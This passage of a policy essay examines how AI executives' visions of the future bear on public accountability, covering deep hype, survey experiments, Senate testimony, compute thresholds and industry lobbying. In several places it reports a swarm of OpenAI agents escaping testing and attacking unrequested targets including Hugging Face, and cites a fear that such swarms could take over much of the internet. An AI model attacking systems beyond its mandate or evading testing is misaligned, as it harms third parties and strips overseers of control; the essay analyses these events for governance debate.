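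The theory's most serious weakness is that almost any text can seem to confirm it. Altman's boldness counts as prophecy, while Barkett reads Amodei's criticism of prophets as "one more performance of reasonableness". Critics of the slowdown proposals sometimes reason this way too. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". If promising wonders and warning of disaster both count as selling, then so would anything else a chief executive wrote. Karpf is more candid about this difficulty, conceding that nobody can read Amodei neutrally, because readers who think he is the good AI leader will see responsibility and those who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism.

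Barkett does suggest a partial way out, which is to ask whether an admission does any work. A real one should narrow the claims that follow or introduce genuine alternatives. Extended to all four operations, this gives a test that a text could fail. An essay would count against the theory if its author:

- disclaimed special foresight and then kept the predictions modest;
- treated leaving the technology unbuilt as a real option;
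- let a risk change the recommendation;
- stated what the company stood to gain, and how the public might manage without it.

### A slowdown essay as a test

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) suits this test well. He held the same job as in 2024, but his company had since moved into the lead, and he now argued that the industry should slow down.

Amodei still speaks as a prophet, but he doesn't begin by rejecting the role. He opens by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The pattern Barkett describes fits Amodei's January essay better. In it, he announces a "rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species", and shortly afterward warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way".

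Amodei still partly treats AI as history's next stage. He hopes it will be the latest "in a long line of technological miracles", but his whole argument assumes that companies and governments can choose how fast it arrives. He doesn't extend that choice to whether it arrives. In the November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Barkett's claim about risk holds up least well. Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One target was Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He thinks a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. These risks lead him to make a new recommendation, which would slow his own company if it were carried out.

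A defender of Barkett could answer that the underlying conclusion hasn't changed, because Anthropic is still building AI. Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks acceptable, and Mowshowitz argues that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This is very close to Barkett's idea that a company's position determines what its leader can say. Amodei does name a condition for stopping, that Anthropic comes to believe it cannot build AI safely, but he leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

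Amodei no longer hides the company's interest. He writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown would spare developers from "sacrificing commercial advantage". In the sequel, he argues that Anthropic could make AI less risky than it would have been without the company. He is still claiming that Anthropic is indispensable, or nearly so, but critics can examine and reject an explicit argument much more easily than a mood.

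Karpf goes too far in thinking that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, a complaint that resembles the one that OpenAI's constraints benefit OpenAI. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the sequel, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause, though most companies would be glad of such protection.

Altman's public language has changed too. In 2023 he doubted that even global surveillance could stop superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for "deliberate choices" about what kind of world to build and for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They now include a "commercial" perspective among the three they use, but describe it as competition that gives people choice and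 prevents a concentration of power. The company's interest therefore still looks much like everyone else's.

These texts are hard to reconcile with the strong version of Barkett's theory, in which frontier firms feel compelled to write in one way. Two chief executives dropped or reversed important parts of the pattern in about two years and kept their jobs. The texts better support a narrower claim, that both men now discuss how fast to build and within what limits but treat the decision to build as settled. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei writes that society must have a say in how the technology "is used", but he does not extend that say to whether anyone should build it.

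## Whether these visions weaken public accountability

Belsunces Gonçalves gives the fullest account of how talk about AI's future could cost the public its power over the companies building it. The account amounts to a causal chain:

1. Company leaders make promises so vague that nobody can be sure what AGI is, when it will arrive or what it will do.
2. "Sociotechnical fictions" fill the gap. These are imagined technologies that people take seriously because scientists and engineers describe them.
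3. Venture capitalists, who back risky young companies in the hope of enormous returns, pay for the attempt to make the fictions real.
4. The money and attention let private actors set the terms of debate. Democratic oversight loses ground, regulation starts to look obsolete, and the companies look like the natural stewards of the future.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the process "deep hype". Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so people can hardly check its promises in the present and may never be disappointed. Ordinary hype about a product, by contrast, rises quickly and usually collapses when the product disappoints. Nuclear fusion can sustain deep hype because its promoters have long presented it as close but not yet achieved. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin can't, because people can clearly tell when a drug fails.

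Nine kinds of uncertainty sustain deep hype. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters can describe AGI as near enough to need investment now but too distant for anyone to have to deliver it yet.

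### Vagueness, fiction and money

Companies are vague about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that doesn't specify what the system must be able to do. It is harder to show that they are vague on purpose. The paper compares them to the tobacco industry, which spread doubt about the dangers of smoking despite strong evidence. But nobody had comparable evidence about when AGI would arrive, so company leaders who gave different dates may simply have disagreed.

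Some of the predictions were also fairly precise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Once people agree on a definition of AGI, they can check in 2028 whether it has arrived. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later, which makes his prediction hard to prove wrong.

The word "fiction" suits Demis Hassabis's suggestion in 2025 that AGI could lead people to colonise the galaxy, but it poorly describes the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which reported that language models improved in a regular way as they grew. Belsunces Gonçalves says ChatGPT's success reinforced that claim and so blurred the line between fiction and fact. But a measured pattern that then predicts the next result is ordinary science, even when a company uses it to raise money.

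Investors paid for the vision. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up, with AGI as the stated aim. Venture capital matters less in 2026, because Google has its advertising profits and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The third link holds if it means that visions attract money, but the money no longer has to come from venture capitalists.

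### What AI progress does to the argument

Belsunces Gonçalves first calls the feasibility of AGI controversial, but later states that AGI is "not technically feasible". The paper offers no new evidence for the stronger claim. Many researchers shared the doubt at the time. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who held that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

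On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach for much of the work. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so there was no existing proof to adapt.

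Progress on paid work has been just as fast. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at first scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Neither result proves that AGI exists. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and an agent that matches professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects falls short of that. But the results do show that the promises can be checked. In 2023 OpenAI said that AGI could help increase abundance, speed up the economy and discover new scientific knowledge. AI has now helped discover new mathematical knowledge, and the index measures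 part of what must happen for the economic promise to come true.

Critics of the companies can therefore no longer safely rely on the claim that AGI is infeasible, or on the related claim that warnings about AI escaping control are "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow real problems. A regulator who had followed the paper's reasoning would have been less ready for the 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

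The argument about power still holds if the visions come true, and it becomes stronger. Companies that built transformative AI would hold the power that critics fear, while those that failed to build it would eventually run out of money. Correct forecasts can also weaken oversight by persuading people that taking part is pointless. For example, if a construction company accurately tells a village that a motorway is coming, the villagers may decide not to attend the planning meeting, which leaves the company to choose the route.

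Some promises remain as hard to check as ever. No benchmark measures whether AI "benefits all of humanity", because that depends on how societies distribute the gains and what people count as a benefit. A theory of deep hype that focused on those promises would be narrower than the original and much harder to refute.

### Rival visions, opposite rules

Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI's champions as people who "reject democratic regulation of markets and technologies". The paper counts Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians", its label for believers in technology and radically free markets. But Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that pausing AI was not enough and that the world had to "Shut it All Down", which governments could do only through some of the strictest controls ever placed on an industry. Marc Andreessen,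 a venture capitalist who appears in the same paper, by contrast considers slowing AI down "a form of murder".

The paper also dates the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause, to six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but the letter came out that March. The error makes a demand for regulation look like part of the publicity that a company leader had started.

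*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes the differences between these camps clearer by comparing one manifesto from each of three movements. The comparison covers the future each manifesto describes, the role it gives to technology, and its views on the social order and how much control people have.

| | Existential risk | Accelerationism | Critical AI scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|
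| Text | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by Andreessen | *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) |
| Main danger | A superintelligence that people cannot control | Stagnation, fear and too many rules | AI that deepens existing inequalities |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | The communities that AI affects |
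| What follows for regulation | An international "off switch" for development | As little regulation as possible | Accountability to those communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

A legislator persuaded by MIRI would support nearly the opposite policies from one persuaded by Andreessen. The effect on oversight therefore depends heavily on which vision prevails, and "AGI hype" is too broad a category to predict it.

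Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that MIRI's plan is undemocratic too, because it leaves the important decisions to experts. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly say that MIRI implicitly favours technocratic government. This is a reasonable worry about how an international halt would work, but it doesn't make MIRI an opponent of regulation. A treaty that elected governments negotiated and ratified would also have more democratic authority than a company's decision to keep building.

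Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each of the three texts treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its proposed remedy. They call this determinism, which is a loose use of the word. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is urging the patient to act. MIRI and DAIR both reason this way, and DAIR explicitly says that people can refuse to build a technology. Visions are more likely to weaken oversight when they present AI as coming whatever anyone decides.

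The comparison can't show how much influence any of these texts has had, and the two researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold, and California later used the same figure. The researchers see a deterministic view of risk in this threshold because it implies that larger models are more dangerous, but officials may have chosen it mainly for convenience.

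### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Company leaders who warn of extinction might weaken accountability by making people less concerned about the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This idea is known as the "distraction hypothesis". The journal Nature took this view in a 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its claim that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

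Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short text, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

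Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

One result from the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check their earlier findings. With 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

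This is good evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a person who worries more about extinction worries less about bias. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a committee with time for one more hearing must choose a subject, while a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A handful of headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of warnings from famous executives.

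In California, concern about AI catastrophes evidently did not stop the legislature from acting on a present harm. The state's frontier AI law concerns catastrophes and would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. But within weeks of signing it in 2025, the governor signed another law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The legislature may still have passed fewer such laws than it would have without the concern about catastrophes.

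### Do visions change what people want from government?

These visions could also weaken oversight by reducing public demand for it. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of saying that transformative AI is close. Some participants read that it would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no timeline. Reading any of the timelines made people more worried about unemployment but did not change their support for limiting automation, funding retraining or paying a universal basic income. The earlier dates generally had no more effect than the later ones.

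Hopeful visions seem to slightly reduce public demand for political intervention. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or a made-up political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. About 64% of those who read nothing wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and the balanced one by 4.0.

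The result for the optimistic statement is probably the best experimental support for the last step in the argument, but it is modest. That statement, like the other two, also slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, though this effect was of borderline statistical significance. People may have become slightly less inclined to say that politicians should step in, but slightly more inclined to choose a rule when they saw a list of policies.

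The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered the share of people willing to sign a petition on AI by about 3 percentage points, from about 45% in the control group. This could weaken oversight even if opinions hardly changed, because legislators notice organised pressure more than private preferences. However, willingness is an unreliable guide to action, since only around 3% of participants went on to sign.

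Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar imbalance on a narrower subject. They told some of 2,142 Americans that AI could save energy and others that it consumed huge amounts. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies, measured from −100 to 100, rose by 5.4 points among people told about the consumption and fell by 4.2 among those told about the savings. The paper's abstract presents the drop as a finding, but it was not significant at the usual 5% level.

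Warnings of extinction may not create much demand for rules either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while threats to jobs and children had the most. An executive who talks about extinction may therefore, intentionally or not, be choosing the danger voters are least likely to organise around.

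None of these experiments tested how people respond to being told that AI is inevitable, the claim that matters most to the theory, and nobody seems to have run one that does. In a fairly simple test, two groups could read the same forecast of what AI will do, but one group would also read that AI is coming whatever governments decide, and the other that its arrival depends on their decisions. If the first group wanted less regulation, or saw less point in asking for it, Belsunces Gonçalves would have much stronger evidence.

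Surveys give little sign that the public has accepted the companies as stewards. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported a May poll in which more than 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Executives at several frontier firms had told Axios they were surprised by such negative views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

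*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. If admiration for the companies were making people complacent, those who trusted them should want less regulation. The polls can't show what people would have wanted if they had never heard the visions. But the public already wants more regulation, so public opinion is unlikely to be the main reason there is so little of it.

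### Visions in the Senate

Legislators may be more susceptible, since company leaders speak to them directly. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. After sorting statements into themes, Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

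The study shows a legislator repeating a company's promise without its qualifications. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Belsunces Gonçalves describes this kind of effect, in which people start to treat an imagined technology as an existing one.

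Senators also repeated the claim that AI development is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that this belief kept senators from considering rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

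Blumenthal's record counts against that conclusion. In the same remarks he compared the industry to a gold rush with "no rules" and too few law enforcers, which sounds like a complaint about missing regulation. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. This requirement would have given the public a power to authorise, which the EU's law still lacks. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing.

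The hearings fit a more limited claim, that belief in inevitability may have removed one option but left other strong ones. Blumenthal had ruled out a pause but was still willing to license the companies. Even this claim is uncertain, because he may have been accurately predicting what Congress would do rather than expressing a belief about technology.

Leach's method also makes the three beliefs look more uniform than they may have been. The study gives examples of each but doesn't report how often witnesses challenged them. It describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but elsewhere counts 21 people who testified. It also classifies the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although Marcus told senators that AGI was not close and Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause.

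Leach identifies a contradiction in the industry's case. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stunt it. The idea of a race with China helps reconcile these claims, because a company can say that AI will arrive anyway and that strict American rules would only let China build it first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use this race strategically to justify sacrificing regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

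Cruz's statement ties a vision of the future to opposition to a particular kind of law more directly than anything in the company essays. But rivalry with China doesn't always help the companies. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy researcher Samm Sacks says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Policies justified this way include export controls on advanced chips, which cost Nvidia sales.

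Congress never passed the licensing framework, but lobbying or other factors that don't depend on company visions could explain that. Battiston and colleagues found that political parties in Europe and the United States seldom mentioned AI in their platforms or on social media. They suggest that politicians gain little from an issue that doesn't divide voters into clear camps and whose effects voters can't yet predict. Their data come from 2024, and AI has since drawn more attention in Washington. But if they are right about the earlier period, Congress might have been just as slow to act even if Altman and Amodei had never published an essay.

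## The claim that regulation is outdated

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that excitement about AGI makes regulation look obsolete. But people who call regulation outdated can mean different things. Some mean that legislatures are too slow, or that nobody can foresee a technology's effects in time to write good rules for it. Others mean that people die when a technology is delayed, or that national rules only help competitors abroad. These problems have conflicting remedies. A slow legislature could let an agency restrict new models quickly, but that would make things worse if the real problem is that restrictions lead to deaths.

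### Laws take too long

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-changing technology and slower-changing rules the pacing problem. The most developed recent account of it is Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei writes that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses", his phrase for millions of highly capable AI systems working in a data centre. He thinks that even governments now willing to act are at least a year behind.

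Amodei still wants governments to regulate AI. He wants outside examiners to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then have something close to a power to authorise models, because it could block an unsafe one or reverse its release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

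In the same essay Amodei also treats drug regulation as outdated, but he considers it too strict, not too weak like AI regulation. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce more candidates than the agencies can handle. He wants the agencies to accept computer simulations in place of some existing tests.

The best objection to the pacing argument is that legislatures sometimes act quickly and are then blocked. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, about seven months after its introduction. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, recalls that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the milder SB 53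 exactly a year later. Companies that opposed the first bill can hardly attribute that year's delay to the inherent slowness of lawmaking.

Officials can also move quickly under existing laws. Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in April 2026. On 12 June, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked access for people who weren't US citizens, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. This quick action left little room for public debate. The pacing problem is therefore a good reason for legislatures to grant general powers early, with limits on their use, instead of writing a statute for each new danger.

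### Nobody can foresee the effects in time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change. For example, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930, and the chemicals seemed very safe. Chemists did not warn that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, when the chemicals were already in millions of fridges and spray cans. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production.

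Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might help somebody make biological weapons, but it didn't know exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure put little burden on companies, and legislators could use what they learned to write better rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because of what Mythos could do to computer security.

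This addresses the lack of knowledge but not the growing difficulty of control. While legislators waited for evidence, the frontier firms grew very large and gained many customers who would now object to losing a model. The evidence Amodei finds most persuasive came from a model that Anthropic built and tested itself, and it is unclear how much the disclosure laws contributed to it.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, rather than waiting for certainty. A legislature can repeal a rule, or write it to expire after two years, but nobody can recall a published model. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that is a better argument against irreversible releases than against temporary rules.

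### Delay costs lives

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen declared that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He listed the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas that hold progress back.

The manifesto lists beliefs with little supporting evidence, but a serious argument lies behind it. Officials have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a dangerous product, the victims can be identified and their families complain, but if they delay a good one, hardly anyone can tell whom it would have saved.

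Some invented numbers help show what the argument depends on. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Suppose the extra year of safety work also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. The delay prevents more deaths than it causes if that chance falls by more than 0.75 percentage points (6 million divided by 800 million). For a one-month test, the threshold is about 0.06 points.

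Andreessen did not estimate how many deaths a delay for safety tests might prevent. Someone who thinks the tests achieve nothing should oppose even a month's delay, but a delay can save lives. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was poor. The drug went on to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in countries that had approved it.

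In medicine, most of the delay comes after an AI system has done its work. Testing a model for a month would add only about 1% to a regulatory process that takes seven or eight years. Andreessen's argument is therefore a better case for reforming drug trials, as Amodei wants to do, than for having no rules for AI.

### National rules only help foreign rivals

If strict rules drive developers abroad, a country may lose the industry and still face the danger from companies its laws cannot reach. OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Nemitz recalls that Altman had also warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. In Washington, the argument is usually about China.

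Many rules, though, apply to selling a product in a place, not to building it there. The EU's duties apply wherever a company is based, so a developer gains no advantage in that market by moving to another continent. Altman withdrew the warning within days, and OpenAI still operates in the EU. CSIS also finds the same basic duties in the EU's rules, the American state laws and the commitments that 20 companies made in Seoul in 2024. Developers must assess dangers, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. A company therefore has little reason to move to avoid these duties.

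The claim is much stronger against a rule that slows development itself. A foreign company could ignore such a rule and keep building for its home market or its country's army.

### The case of the outdated threshold

California's threshold of 10^26 training operations allows a more exact test of whether regulation is outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years.

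| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the limit | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months, so adopting the EU's lower number would gain California only that much time. The sixfold rate is an estimate of a past trend, and the requirement for a particular capability may fall faster or more slowly.

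Several powerful Anthropic models have apparently already escaped the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes training after the initial run, which California also counts, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape it.

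A commenter on the same post thinks Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If so, the company counts as a frontier developer, but the duties for each frontier model, such as publishing a report when the model is released, don't apply to its smaller models.

The threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in estimates by the research group Epoch AI. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but not its o3. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The tests were run under different conditions, so the exact gap is uncertain. o3 probably scored higher because it received much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

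None of this makes the rest of the law obsolete. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as for one trained with twice as many. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it relied on a computing threshold, warning that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, but he later signed a law with the same threshold.

Falling costs do create one problem that lowering the threshold won't solve. If a dangerous capability becomes 36 times cheaper in two years, many more organisations can afford it, including some in countries with no rules. backslashN worries that this undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Even if a regulator keeps lowering the threshold, it will have more and more developers to watch.

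### Rules that can keep up

One alternative is delegated rule-making, in which a legislature sets the purpose of a law and lets an agency adjust the details. The EU's AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if the model poses a systemic risk. Similarly, American chemists used to evade drug bans by slightly altering a molecule, so since 1984 the attorney general has been able to ban a new substance temporarily without waiting for Congress.

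An agency with the power to extend a law quickly can use that power unfairly. Under an earlier version of SB 53, California's attorney general would have proposed extending the law to smaller developers, and the legislature would have decided whether to do so. CSIS describes this process as slower than the EU's but more democratic. Legislators dropped the provision. For a federal agency to have the power to extend a law, Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

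A law can also set dates for review, as California does with the yearly review listed in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But at a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold that was right in January would be almost six times too high by December, and the legislature would still have to act on each review's recommendations. A statute could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless an agency objected.

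California has at least shown that it can revisit AI regulation quickly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53.

Lawmakers could also regulate capability directly. A law might apply to any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, however many operations it took to train. But somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and no agency can test everything. Tests also become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models all score near the top and the results no longer distinguish them.

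Regulators can still use a rough threshold to decide which developers must test their models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. These developers would have to test for the same four dangers that Amodei lists. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and a threshold based on capability might come later. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because an error in the threshold matters less when crossing it only triggers a test.

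Replacing operations with another single measure would probably fail in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pacing development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. A company could get around a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning.

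### What companies say and what they lobby for

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper that calls for audits of AI systems, incident reporting and a public wealth fund. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, compares these proposals with the company's record. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and campaigners found that it was one of several companies that had helped to weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nemitz concludes that OpenAI is using the paper to manage its reputation while its lobbyists resist binding rules.

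The record on SB 1047 is the strongest part of this case, especially because Altman had suggested licensing to the Senate a year earlier. But Nemitz also holds against OpenAI the lobbying for secrecy about data centres by Microsoft, a separate company. He suspects that OpenAI wants a "regulatory moat", meaning rules so expensive to follow that only established companies can afford to comply. His evidence is a passage in favour of stronger controls on certain models and a lively market in less powerful ones. Rules that exempt small developers are a poor way to keep them out, though they might discourage one from growing into a rival.

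OpenAI has since changed its position. In August, after its models had escaped testing and attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had also opposed that law. The change may be sincere, but it came after an incident that made opposition hard to defend.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether federal law should override state law (preemption). Supporters reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would be wasteful because a model is the same product in every state. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework to replace them.

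Preemption becomes a way to avoid regulation if the federal law that replaces the state laws is weak or unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules described preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the new system would need. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that Anthropic instead asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

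People connected with the companies have also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee wants one national standard, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman donated as an individual, and 15 months after the committee's launch he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. The industry doesn't have a single position, but voters who want stricter rules now depend partly on Anthropic's money to compete with Brockman's.

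### What would prove capture

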